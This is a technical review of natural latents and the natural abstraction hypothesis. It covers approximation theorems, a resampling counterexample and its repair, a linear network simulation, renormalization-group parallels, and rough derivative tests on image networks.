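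Allowing some mediation error lowers the minimum redundancy error quickly at first. With a correlation of 0.8, the two variables share 0.74 bits. An exact mediator has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits, but allowing a mediation error of 0.05 bits lowers this minimum to about 0.25 bits. No latent over this pair gets both errors below 0.16 bits. The post derives these limits for stochastic redundancy, and they also apply to deterministic redundancy because it is stricter.

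### Agents whose predictions differ slightly

Alice and Bob made exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Real agents never do, so we want a version of the theorem for predictions that are merely close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the obvious version is false.

The post measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of bits of evidence that one observation provides for the true distribution over the other. Its example is a communication channel that takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is random and unrelated to the input if it's broken. One agent assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and the other assigns the same probability to it working.

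Moving from either view to the other takes about 50 bits of evidence, which is tiny compared with a million-bit message. The first agent can use the whole input as a natural latent. This latent mediates exactly, and the output determines it except in the rare case of a broken channel, which contributes an error of about 10⁶ × 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. The second agent can use an empty latent, with a mediation error of about the same size. Both latents are almost perfectly natural, yet the first contains a million bits about the system and the second contains none. With a longer channel and a suitably smaller probability, this gap can grow exponentially with the divergence.

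Some readers doubted that this was a fault. One pointed out that a short paper describing a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, although the paper contains far fewer bits than the brain. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis about the channel instead of looking for one that covers both. That seems right for this channel, where the two hypotheses are obvious, but it doesn't give a theorem for agents whose disagreements are harder to separate.

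Two results offer partial repairs. A July 2024 addition to the post builds each agent's latent by redrawing every variable given all the others, and bounds how far apart two such latents can be. The bound loosens as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre. An August 2024 theorem guarantees that if a latent stays natural when the weights of the hypotheses in a mixture change, it is natural under each hypothesis separately. Neither latent in the channel example meets this condition, because each has an error of about half a million bits when the working and broken hypotheses have equal weight.

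The 2025 theorem still requires the agents' predictions to agree exactly. It allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in agreement.

### The resampling counterexamples

Wentworth and Lorell ran into a separate difficulty when they tried to connect the stochastic and deterministic forms. Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, because one can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but deterministic ones give the cleaner guarantee. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error.

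They published their own proof that August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with an error at most nine times as large. It relied on an intermediate result from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), which starts with a latent Λ that satisfies both stochastic redundancy conditions to within a small error and replaces it with a new variable Λ′, drawn from the probabilities for Λ given X₂ alone. In the coin example, this means using the second batch to work out how likely each bias is, then drawing a bias with those probabilities. By construction, X₁ adds nothing about Λ′ once X₂ is known. The paper claimed that the other redundancy condition would also still hold, with only a modestly larger error.

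In October 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that this is false. They found a family of distributions in which the ratio of the new error to the old ones grows without limit, so no fixed multiple of the old errors can bound the new one. Their examples involve extreme values, and one test used probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹¹. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

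They then looked for a version that would hold, and in the same discussion proved a weaker result about KL divergence. If one imposes both redundancy conditions on a distribution, one after the other, the result's divergence from the original is at most the sum of the divergences from imposing each condition separately. This bound doesn't restore the claim about resampling.

On 31 October 2025 Lorell proved that claim with a different measure of error, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions with their average, and equals the information that a single sample provides about which of the two it came from. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the original redundancy errors and the new variable is drawn given X₁, one new redundancy error is zero, and the others satisfy

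new redundancy error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

new mediation error ≤ (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)²

If all the original errors equal ε, the new ones are therefore at most 9ε. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which the square root of this divergence obeys and KL divergence does not. A reader suggested that the difference also arises because KL divergence averages over only one of the distributions, so an outcome that is very rare there can add very little to it, even if resampling makes that outcome common.

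Lorell was unsure whether to move the rest of the theory to the new measure, and wanted a better reason than that the proof works. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed one bit, so by this measure the two agents with the million-bit channel are almost as far apart as possible. They no longer appear to nearly agree, but this doesn't yet give a theorem about agents who nearly agree.

As of July 2026, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* still described the step from stochastic to deterministic latents as open in general, and claimed to settle only the Gaussian case. A new proof of the general statement appeared on 11 August 2026, and a note on the 2025 post now links to it. The new proof is too recent to rely on heavily, because the mistake in the first one went unnoticed for about eight weeks.

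The theorem about mediators and its consequences for Alice and Bob do not use resampling, and the counterexamples do not affect them. They are proved for deterministic natural latents with errors in either condition, if the agents make the same predictions and divide the system in the same way. The Jensen-Shannon result is also proved, but nobody has yet rebuilt the whole theory using that measure.

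### Choosing the variables

Natural latents also depend on how we divide the system into X₁ and X₂. Suppose two particles of equal mass move along a line, with independent Gaussian positions whose standard deviations are 1 mm and 3 mm. The positions share no information, so the empty latent is an exact natural latent. The particles' centre of mass and separation describe the same system just as completely. But these two quantities have a correlation of −0.8, so they share 0.74 bits, and no latent over them gets both errors below 0.16 bits.

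Wentworth's reply to this objection is that physics is local, which favours variables that describe what is happening at a particular place, such as each particle's position. The separation between the particles involves two places, and if the particles are far apart, nothing near either one responds to it directly. This is a good reason to prefer the description that uses each particle's position in a physical simulation.

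Locality does not determine how to group the variables. The coin's bias was a poor natural latent for single flips but an excellent one when the same flips were grouped into batches of 100. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large groups because their error bound gets worse as the number of parts increases. They assume that the two agents already share a division into parts. A reviewer of the 2023 post noted that it was still unclear how an agent should pick out the variables from a general stream of data, though he was content to leave that question for later. Picking them out is harder when the data has no obvious spatial layout, as in a body of text.

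### How the information is encoded

A further objection is that information theory ignores how information is encoded. Entropy and mutual information stay the same under any reversible relabelling, so the theorems can identify a natural latent only up to such a relabelling. For example, they give no reason to describe a gear by its temperature and rotation speed rather than by two weighted sums of them.

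The guarantee of translation has the same limitation. "Determines" means only that a function exists, and computing it may be infeasible. For example, the product of two large primes determines the primes, so their conditional entropy given the product is zero. But if each prime has a thousand digits, no known method would recover them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Alice's latent could in principle be just as hard to compute from Bob's.

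The reviewer of the 2023 *Natural Latents* described a milder case, in which an agent with a lot of computing power might drop the concept of a tree and keep a complete classification of tree types. The classification contains the same information, so the theorems still apply, but the agent may no longer store "tree" in a form that is easy to find. The reviewer thought this was acceptable for communication, where the agent can do the inference itself, but less acceptable for someone trying to read the concept directly from the agent's internal model.

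Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited bandwidth will often represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable sufficient to predict one part from another. They offer this as an intuition, without a proof. They also accept that agents who can translate in principle still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

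## Calculations on simulated physical systems

The theorems do not show how small the summaries are, so Wentworth tried to find out by calculation. In 2021 he built a random network of 50,000 variables, each interacting directly only with its neighbours. He then counted how many numbers it took to summarise one region for predictions about a distant one.

### The 50,000-node network

Wentworth laid out the network with a Delaunay triangulation, which joins points scattered over a plane into a mesh of triangles. Nodes far apart on the plane are then many steps apart in the network, as in physical space. Each node is a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise, and he drew the weights at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. He pictured a solid object in a heat bath, where small chunks of the object pull elastically on each other and thermal noise jostles them.

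He randomly picked three neighbourhoods of about 110 nodes each. The first contained 109 nodes and the second 129, so the covariances between them form a table, C, with 109 rows and 129 columns. He counted the non-zero singular values of C, which are the strengths of its independent directions.

To see why this count is the size of the summary, write X and Y for the two neighbourhoods and Σ for the covariance matrix of X with itself, and measure every variable from its average. For Gaussian variables, the best prediction of Y from X is

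E[Y | X] = Cᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

and the uncertainty around that prediction is the same whatever X turns out to be. The prediction therefore contains everything that X reveals about Y. The SVD writes C as U D Vᵀ, where D is a diagonal matrix with r non-zero entries, so

E[Y | X] = V D (Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ X)

Only r of the numbers in the brackets affect the prediction, so those r numbers mediate between the neighbourhoods. If r is 3, three numbers replace 109. A smaller set of weighted sums would not be enough, because the prediction can vary in r independent directions.

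Wentworth took the weights of the summary variables directly from the columns of U. This is slightly wrong when the nodes within X are correlated. If Y depends only on X₁, and X₂ is merely correlated with X₁, the column of U gives weight to both, although X₁ alone is the right summary. The factor Σ⁻¹ corrects the weights and doesn't change the number of summary variables.

The table gives the singular values as fractions of the largest one for each pair.

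| Singular value | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.078 |
| 3rd | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4th | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5th | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6th | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7th | 8.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8th | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A computer stores these numbers to about 16 significant digits, so values near 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest are indistinguishable from zero. With that cutoff, Wentworth counted at most seven summary variables for the first pair and at most eight for the second. But an SVD often loses half the digits, and he usually trusts values only down to about 10⁻⁸ times the largest. That leaves about three summary variables for each pair.

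He then checked whether the same summary of neighbourhood 1 would work for both distant neighbourhoods. If every new destination needed different variables, the total could be large even though each summary was small. The first two singular vectors on the neighbourhood 1 side were almost the same for both destinations, with correlations of about 0.996. The next few were also similar, and the rest showed no match above the noise. The comparison used the columns of U without the correction by Σ⁻¹, so the summaries themselves may agree somewhat less closely than these vectors do.

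### Why the summary is not just the boundary

The variables on the edge of a neighbourhood form a Markov blanket, which is the same for every distant neighbourhood. The result would be trivial if the SVD had only recovered these variables.

To test this, Wentworth kept the centre of a neighbourhood fixed and expanded it outward. In a typical run, the number of boundary variables grew while the number of summary variables stayed flat. In a regular triangular mesh, for example, there are 91 nodes within five steps of a centre and 331 within ten. The outermost ring grows from 30 nodes to 60, so a summary that was just the boundary would double in size.

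All the information that reaches the distant neighbourhood has to pass through the boundary variables, but most of what those variables contain doesn't reach it.

### How far the result depends on the set-up

The count of three variables depends on the numerical cut-off. For neighbourhoods 1 and 3, the gap is clear: the fourth singular value is about 100,000 times smaller than the third. For neighbourhoods 1 and 2, the fourth is only about 190 times smaller than the third, and a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ would have given two variables and 10⁻⁹ would have given four.

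Covariance depends on units, so a small covariance can still be important. If we record a temperature in thousandths of a degree, its covariance with every other variable rises a thousandfold, but it contains no more information. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (Kline and Palmer, 2021) ranks combinations of the variables in X by λ, the fraction of a combination's variance that remains once Y is known. This fraction does not depend on units. A combination whose correlation with Y is ρ has λ = 1 − ρ² and carries ½ log₂(1/λ) bits about Y.

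The same mathematics gives a cut-off for including a combination in the best summary. If a bit of information about Y is worth β bits of storage, the combination belongs only if β is greater than 1/(1 − λ), which is 1.2 for a correlation of 0.9 and 100 for a correlation of 0.1. Wentworth's singular values can't be converted to correlations without the variances inside each neighbourhood. They show how many directions have large raw covariance, which may not be the number that carry most of the information.

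Two variables in a network like this become correlated through treks, which are pairs of directed paths that start at the same node and end at the two variables. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2010), in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*, proved that, for all but exceptional choices of weights, the number of non-zero singular values depends only on the arrows. It equals the smallest number of nodes that block every trek between the two regions, counting a node twice if it has to block both paths of a trek. If the arrows leave 30 separate routes between two neighbourhoods, an exact summary needs 30 variables, even though most of the singular values are tiny but not zero. The simulation is therefore evidence for an approximate form of abstractability, in which signals along most routes become negligible.

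Wentworth also tried Erdős–Rényi graphs, which connect nodes at random without regard to position. With 50,000 nodes and six links per node, a typical pair is only about six steps apart, whereas a square mesh of that size is over 200 nodes across. He didn't expect small summaries there, but the method worked "surprisingly well", with about 10 or 12 summary variables. These matched between destinations only some of the time. This suggests that distance makes summaries smaller and more consistent, but also that part of the effect has little to do with space. Some of it probably occurs because multiplying many random weights together tends to make a few directions dominate.

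Wentworth set the weights at the boundary between two regimes. With much smaller weights, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and the summary is empty. With much larger weights, a single pattern dominates the whole network, and the summary is one variable. He thought anything more complicated was most likely to appear at the boundary, and argued that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere. This is reasonable for networks that differ only in the overall size of their random weights, but it doesn't cover a network whose weights someone has arranged to preserve many separate signals, such as a bundle of well-insulated telephone wires.

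A reader raised a related worry about controlled systems, such as thermostats and animals, which adjust many things at once to keep some quantity steady. Random weights will almost never produce that kind of coordination. Wentworth expected the controlled quantity to be a natural abstraction itself, because information about it has to be available wherever the adjustments happen, but he hadn't worked out the mathematics.

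The detailed figures all come from one run. He reported that other runs usually looked similar, sometimes with two, four or five summary variables, and that the main failures occurred when two neighbourhoods were very close or overlapped. He gave no statistics over many runs. He also used a random linear world, because the calculation was easy in it, rather than the realistic simulation he had proposed.

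### Why he gave up local linear approximation

Wentworth planned to extend the method to nonlinear systems by treating them as linear over small ranges of states. He hoped to learn from examples and build theory from there. About six months into the project, he wrote that this approach had run "straight into a brick wall" because of chaos.

Wentworth had hoped to measure how quickly small errors grow near each state and use this to work out which information the system would lose, but rapid error growth is not enough to destroy information.

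Suppose a colony of cells doubles every hour. If we know its size to within 1% now, we will still know it to within 1% in ten hours, although the error measured in cells will have grown about a thousandfold. Now suppose we repeatedly double a position on a circular track one kilometre long, measured from a starting line. After ten doublings, an uncertainty of one metre has grown to 1,024 metres, which is longer than the track, so we can no longer infer anything about the position from the original measurement. The derivative of each step is 2 in both cases, but the track loops round and brings distant positions together, which we cannot detect from the derivative at any single point.

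Wentworth made the argument in terms of trajectories. A chaotic system eventually returns very close to an earlier state, without ever repeating itself exactly. Before it returns, it leaves the small range of states where the linear approximation holds. Within that range, we can measure how quickly nearby trajectories separate, but we can't tell whether the system is chaotic or what information chaos will erase.

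This undermines the plan to find the summaries of a gas or the weather by taking derivatives around one state. It also means the count of three in the linear network is not evidence about chaotic systems, whatever weights one chooses. The result still holds for the linear network, because the linear approximation is exact there. The method should also still work for systems with enough friction that small disturbances die out.

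The local version of the hypothesis is also unaffected, because it only concerns small changes. The telephone theorem is unaffected because it doesn't assume linearity. Wentworth arrived at it only after the linear plan had failed.

One reader thought Wentworth had been too quick to decide that his methods must handle chaos, since many useful systems aren't chaotic and the telephone theorem doesn't need chaos to explain lost information. Wentworth agreed that the theorem was much more general. He dropped the linear approach because he thought chaos was central to abstraction in practice, so a method that couldn't handle it would miss the cases he cared about most.

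### Coarse-graining in physics

Physicists have a related problem when they describe a material at larger and larger scales. Renormalization group methods repeatedly replace blocks of small variables with fewer, coarser ones, and the hard part is often choosing the coarse variables. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) trained a neural network to choose the variables for each block that had the most mutual information with the block's surroundings. They excluded a buffer zone next to the block so that short-range correlations didn't count.

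This is very close to Wentworth's rule, but they were not testing his hypothesis, which came later. They wanted an algorithm that could find the important variables in a physical system without prior knowledge of it. One test case was the Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When they used one variable to represent a block of four spins, the network weighted all four equally, so the variable followed the block's average magnetisation. Physicists had found the same variable by hand and had long used it.

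In a different model, Koch-Janusz and Ringel added pairs of spins strongly coupled to each other but to nothing else. The network gave these pairs no weight, although they formed a conspicuous regular pattern. This result is relevant to a reader's question to Wentworth about whether one could find the summary just by looking for the strongest patterns inside a neighbourhood. Wentworth thought this would work if the neighbourhood was large enough to contain parts that were far from each other. In a small block, the strongest pattern can be unrelated to anything outside it.

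Koch-Janusz and Ringel fixed the number of coarse variables in advance, so their experiment doesn't show how many are needed. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, answered that for certain systems on the surface of a long cylinder. They considered a block v and a distant environment e, with a buffer between them. When the buffer is long,

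P(v | e) ≈ P(v) (1 + ε r_v r_e)

Here r_v is a single number computed from the edge of the block, r_e is a single number computed from the edge of the environment, and ε is the correlation between them. r_v contains all the information the block has about the environment, apart from corrections that shrink much faster than ε. In the Ising model at its critical temperature, where correlations have the longest range, r_v is the total magnetisation along the block's edge.

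Physicists know the decay rates for this model exactly. At a distance of n circumferences, ε is e^(−πn/4), and the next-strongest contribution is e^(−2πn).

| Length of buffer, in circumferences | Strength of the magnetisation | Next-strongest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.000003 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.000000007 |

Both contributions vanish in the limit of infinite distance, so a summary that kept only what survives in that limit would be empty. At three circumferences, the block still shares about 0.006 bits with its environment, and practically all of that is in the magnetisation. The useful summary here therefore exists only at finite distances and has one variable, the magnetisation. Something similar probably happens in Wentworth's network, where some patterns fade more slowly than others and eventually dominate.

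Gordon and colleagues derived the result analytically and checked it numerically by gradually raising β, the value of a bit about the environment, until it became worth keeping any information about the block. This happened at the predicted value, 1/ε², although the cylinder in the check was only three spins around. The cylinder helps keep the summary small because all the information must pass along a narrow tube. On an open plane at the critical temperature, correlations decay as a power of distance instead of exponentially, so the lesser contributions remain significant over longer distances.

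*Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest parallel to Wentworth's count. They studied a quasicrystal, a tiling of squares and rhombi that has long-range order but never repeats. A configuration of the system is a choice of edges such that every vertex touches exactly one chosen edge. Their algorithm compressed the configuration in one patch into a string of bits, adding bits one at a time and training each code to keep as much information as possible about the distant environment.

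The information kept by the code stopped increasing at a length of four bits for patches centred on a vertex with eight connections, and at two bits for patches centred on a vertex with three. In the eight-connection patches, only eight of the sixteen possible four-bit codes occurred, all equally often, and they corresponded to the eight directions leading away from the centre. The summary is therefore one variable with eight values, which three bits can label without loss. Since the algorithm's three-bit codes nevertheless kept less information than its four-bit codes, the figure of four must partly reflect the kinds of code the algorithm could learn.

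Gökmen and colleagues found the same variables in patches about six times as wide, which contain roughly 34 times as many edges. Wentworth did a similar check with larger neighbourhoods, but this system is neither linear nor Gaussian. Codes built from weighted sums of the edges did as well as codes from nonlinear networks, so linear methods can sometimes find the right summary in a nonlinear system. But the algorithm estimates mutual information with a trained classifier, which could miss small contributions. Gökmen and colleagues also chose a system they already suspected would look alike at different scales, so the result is only weak evidence about how common small summaries are.

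Later work uses different rules for choosing coarse variables. *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) minimizes the information that the discarded variables share with each other, and cites a proof that this is equivalent to keeping the most information about the surroundings. The rule in *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) is stricter, because each step must preserve a region's information about everything outside it, including its immediate neighbours. This brings the coarse variables closer to the role of a Markov blanket, and there is less reason to expect that only a few will be needed.

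Researchers have also applied these ideas to change over time, where chaos caused Wentworth's difficulty. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes methods for finding features of a system with long-range correlations in time, and reports that one of them recovered important features of complex physical and biological systems. These methods use a system's statistics instead of its derivatives at one state, so Wentworth's argument against local linear approximation doesn't rule them out.

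## The rough tests on an image classifier and image generators

Derivatives take little computation in a trained neural network, so the local version of the hypothesis is easier to test there than in a gas. In 2022 Wentworth ran two small experiments on networks that handle images. One failed, and he judged the other a success. He has discussed them mostly in the comments on his post *The Pragmascope Idea*, which appeared by August of that year.

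A pragmascope, from the Greek *pragma* (thing), would be software that takes in a trained network, perhaps with its training data, and outputs the summaries the network has learned. Wentworth compared it to a thermometer, which is useful because a single number for each object predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch. The corresponding regularity for a pragmascope would be convergence, meaning that different networks trained on the same data learn subsets of the same summaries.

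He did not yet know what form the output should take, so he proposed to start by translating whatever one network had learned into the terms of another, without first dividing it into separate concepts. Both experiments grew out of that proposal and were aimed at convergence. Only the one on an image generator also tested whether distant parts share a small summary.

### The steepest directions of a digit classifier

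A network's loss measures how wrong its outputs are on the training data. Large networks usually have more parameters than they need, so many settings bring the loss to zero. These settings form the floor of a long valley, and moving up its walls raises the loss. The data constrain the parameters most tightly in the directions where the walls are steepest, so those directions are a reasonable guess at what the network has learned. They are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss.

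Wentworth proposed training two networks with different architectures on the same data until both reached zero loss. For each steep direction in the first network, an experimenter would find a small change to the training data that would move that network's trained parameters in that direction, then calculate how the same change would move the second network's parameters. He predicted that these movements would approximately match the second network's own steep directions.

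When a reader asked what this meant in practice, he gave a formula. If the training images xₙ change by small amounts dxₙ, the best parameters change by dθ, where

H dθ = − Σₙ (dfₙ/dθ)ᵀ Lₙ″ (dfₙ/dxₙ) dxₙ

H is the Hessian, fₙ is the network's output for image n, and Lₙ″ is the second derivative of the loss on that image with respect to the output. For example, suppose a one-parameter model outputs θx, the loss is half the squared error, and the target is 6 when x is 3, so training gives θ = 2. If x rises by 0.03, the formula becomes 9 dθ = −3 × 2 × 0.03, so θ falls by 0.02. The new output is 1.98 × 3.03 = 5.9994.

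Wentworth tried the idea on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. A handful of images that the network misclassified, or only just classified correctly, dominated all the effects. He concluded that the phenomenon he hypothesised "just wasn't super relevant".

The formula suggests a reason. Each image counts in proportion to Lₙ″, which, with the usual loss function for classifiers, is close to zero when the network is confident. With only two possible answers, Lₙ″ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. An image with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, and one with p = 0.99999 has a weight of about 0.00001. If ten of MNIST's 60,000 training images had p = 0.5 and the rest had p = 0.99999, the ten would have a total weight of 2.5 and the rest a total of 0.6. The steep directions would then mostly reflect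 those ten images, unless the outputs for the rest were far more sensitive to the parameters.

A reader had expected such images to count heavily and asked whether Wentworth had tried reweighting the data. He answered that something like that might work, but he hadn't spent much time on it before moving on. The attempt is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis. It mainly showed that this method of finding what a classifier has learned picks out the wrong thing.

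The same reader had predicted a different failure before hearing the result. If every picture has a white background, a network can use any combination of the unchanging background pixels to set its average output. Nothing would make two networks use the same combination, so a change in the data designed for one would have little of its intended effect on the other. Another reader thought the experiment was uninformative even if it succeeded, because two networks with zero loss must behave almost identically on the data, and that alone would make their Hessians similar. Neither objection was properly tested.

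### Derivatives of an image generator

Wentworth then turned to a small generative network, also trained on MNIST, that takes in a list of numbers called a latent vector and outputs an image. The latent vector is a latent variable in the sense used so far, since it explains the image without appearing in it, but it is not necessarily a natural latent.

He computed the Jacobian of the image with respect to the latent vector. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and, say, 16 latent numbers, this is a table with 784 rows and 16 columns. The SVD splits the table into pairs. Each pair contains a direction of change in the latent vector and the pattern of pixel changes it produces, with a number for the strength of the effect.

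A large singular value marks a way the picture can easily change, which Wentworth called a degree of freedom. For a handwritten 7, one such change might be a slight slant and another a thicker stroke. A singular value near zero marks a pattern of pixel changes that no small change in the latent vector can produce. With 16 latent numbers, at least 768 of the 784 independent patterns cannot be produced this way.

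He first checked for convergence. He took two trained generators, found a latent vector for each that produced nearly the same image, and compared the patterns of pixel change. Roughly the same patterns were degrees of freedom in both generators. He compared them in pixels because the latent numbers are arbitrary. The third latent number might control slant in one generator and have no particular meaning in the other, but both generators draw on the same grid of pixels.

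To test abstractability, he divided the image into chunks. The rows of the Jacobian that belong to one chunk form a smaller table, and its SVD gives the latent directions that chunk is sensitive to. He compared these directions across non-adjacent chunks and reported in the comments on *The Pragmascope Idea* that the chunks depended strongly on the same few directions and otherwise on different ones, so the local version's prediction was "basically correct".

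He added that all of it was "rough heuristic testing" and that he had not carefully derived the predictions from his theory. His account includes no singular values, no number of shared directions, no threshold for "strongly" and no code. He didn't say how many pictures he tried or how he chose the chunks. Readers can check whether the procedure makes sense, but not whether another person looking at the same numbers would have called the prediction correct.

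### From shared directions to mediation

The link between shared directions and mediation takes a few lines of algebra. Call the two chunks A and B, and let J_A and J_B be their rows of the Jacobian. Move the latent vector by a small random amount d, whose entries are independent Gaussian nudges with variance 1. To a first approximation the chunks change by J_A d and J_B d. The covariance between those changes is

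E[(J_A d)(J_B d)ᵀ] = J_A E[ddᵀ] J_Bᵀ = J_A J_Bᵀ

because E[ddᵀ], the table of covariances between independent nudges of variance 1, is the identity matrix. This product does the same job as the table of covariances between neighbourhoods in *Computing Natural Abstractions*, so its non-zero singular values again count the summary variables.

To hold the shared directions fixed, collect them in the matrix V, as before, and split the nudge into two pieces:

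d = V s + w, where s = Vᵀd and w = (I − VVᵀ) d

The list s says how far the latent vector moved along each shared direction, and w is the rest of the movement. The two are uncorrelated, because w has no component along V, and for Gaussian variables this means that they are independent. Someone who knows s therefore knows nothing about w. For that person the contribution J_A V s is a constant, so any remaining covariance between the chunks comes from w:

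Cov(A, B | s) = J_A (I − VVᵀ) J_Bᵀ

If this is zero, s mediates between the chunks, at least for small changes around one picture.

Suppose each chunk is a single number, and the latent numbers z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent with variance 1:

A = 10z₁ + z₂ and B = 10z₁ + z₃

A and B each have a variance of 101 and their covariance is 100, so their correlation is 100/101, or 0.99. They share 2.8 bits of information. Once z₁ is fixed, A varies only with z₂ and B only with z₃, so they share no information, as the hypothesis predicts.

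If the second chunk is instead B = 10z₁ + z₂, the correlation rises only from 0.99 to 1, so it barely distinguishes the two cases. But fixing z₁, the strongest shared direction, now removes 99% of the variance in each chunk and still leaves them perfectly correlated, because both equal z₂ plus a constant.

In this second case a single number, 10z₁ + z₂ rather than z₁, mediates between the chunks. A single number always mediates when each chunk is only one number, because a chunk mediates between itself and anything else. The count of shared directions is therefore not very informative unless the chunks are large enough to need many. Two chunks of ten pixels each, where pixel i in both chunks responds only to zᵢ, share ten equally strong directions. No smaller set will make the chunks independent, so this would be a real failure of the local version.

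The second case also shows that Wentworth's wording is looser than mediation. He asked whether chunks were "not highly sensitive" to the same further directions. Both chunks respond to z₂ only a tenth as much as to z₁, which might well pass. How serious the mistake is depends on how finely one can read the pixels. Add independent Gaussian noise to each chunk, and the information they share is:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Information shared | Information still shared once z₁ is fixed |
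|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.15 bits | 2.83 bits |
| 1 | 2.84 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 3 | 1.34 bits | 0.007 bits |

z₁ alone is nearly a perfect summary when the noise is 3, but it misses almost half the shared information when the noise is 0.1. The result of a sensitivity-based test therefore can't be turned into a claim about mediation without a stated noise level, and Wentworth reported none.

### How much of the result is built in

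A generator computes every pixel from its latent vector. The whole latent vector determines every chunk of the image, so once it is known, one chunk provides no further information about another. The latent vector therefore mediates between the chunks by construction, whether or not the network is trained. This also holds for generators that add independent noise to each pixel.

So the existence of a mediator in such a network is not evidence for abstractability. The designer also chose the size of the latent vector, so a summary of 16 numbers for a 784-pixel picture may reflect only that choice. Wentworth's comments don't discuss this, but it follows from how generators work. The informative parts of his result are that the chunks strongly share only a few of the available latent directions and that their other responses are separate.

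Even these could result from simple counting. Suppose there are ten latent numbers and each chunk responds strongly to seven directions. Any two sets of seven must share at least four directions, because seven plus seven is four more than ten. If the sets point in random directions, their average overlap, measured by adding up the squared cosines of the angles between them, is 7 × 7/10, or 4.9 out of a possible 7. With 100 latent numbers, it is 0.49. Strong sharing would therefore be expected in the small network but surprising in the large one, so we can't tell how surprising it is without knowing the size of the latent vector. The separateness of the remaining responses would be more surprising in a small network than in a large one.

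Wentworth did not mention running the test on an untrained generator, which would be a useful comparison. In Wentworth's random linear networks, multiplying many random weights probably produced part of the result, and a generator with several layers also multiplies many weights. If a generator with random weights passed the test about as well as the trained one, training on real pictures would explain little of the trained generator's result.

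Handwritten digits are also an easy case. About four-fifths of the pixels in MNIST are black, and a chunk in the corner that is always black is independent of everything else, so it would pass the test for separateness without providing any evidence. The rest of the picture is one or a few pen strokes by the same person, so it isn't surprising if slant and thickness affect most of it together. Finding that distant patches share only a few directions would be much more impressive in a photograph of a street, which contains dozens of objects that can change separately.

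Non-adjacent chunks may also be too close to count as distant, since in a picture 28 pixels wide they may be only a few pixels apart. Abstractability concerns variables with many noisy intermediaries between them, but a generator computes all the chunks from a common source rather than passing information from one to the next through such intermediaries. The test can show that the pictures have the statistical structure the hypothesis predicts, but not that distance and noise produced it.

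These doubts are mostly about missing comparisons, so repeating the tests could settle them without much work. The experimenter would remove the shared directions one at a time and measure how much information the chunks still share, over many pictures and at a stated noise level. If a trained generator lost nearly all the shared information after two or three directions out of a hundred were removed, and an untrained one did not, that would be good evidence for the local version of the hypothesis in that generator. Wentworth estimated in 2022 that running a computational experiment and exploring its results takes him a couple of weeks at most.

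### Networks that differ inside

The reader who had asked about reweighting also questioned what the generator experiment could reveal about a network. This reader thought such methods were too local, because they can describe how a network behaves on the data manifold, the small fraction of possible pictures that resemble the training data, but networks with very different internals can behave identically there.

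A generator with two linear layers makes the point exactly. Let the hidden layer be h = W₁z and the image be W₂h. A second generator can scramble its hidden layer with any invertible matrix M, so that h′ = MW₁z, and undo the scrambling in the next layer by using W₂M⁻¹. Both generators produce the same image from every latent vector:

W₂M⁻¹MW₁z = W₂W₁z

Their Jacobians are also identical, so the chunks share the same directions in both. But a unit in the first hidden layer that tracks slant may have no counterpart in the second, where information about slant is spread over every unit. No test that uses only the derivatives of the image with respect to the latent vector can distinguish the two.

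Wentworth had already conceded most of this. When he first mentioned the generator experiment, he said that it had gone much better than the classifier one but had revealed little about the insides of networks. The generator experiment also had little bearing on peak breadth, the subject of the classifier experiment. Peak breadth is his term for how wide or narrow the good region of parameters is.

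The objection is damaging if the test is meant for the pragmascope, which would have to read concepts out of a network's internals. It matters little for abstractability, which is a claim about the world and not about networks. A generator is then a convenient stand-in for the pictures it learned from, because one can take its derivative, which isn't possible with a collection of photographs. Wentworth later gave a similar reason for preferring image networks to language models. He and Lorell were less interested in the internals of networks than in the patterns in the environment that networks learn, and pixels are closer to the physical world than words are.

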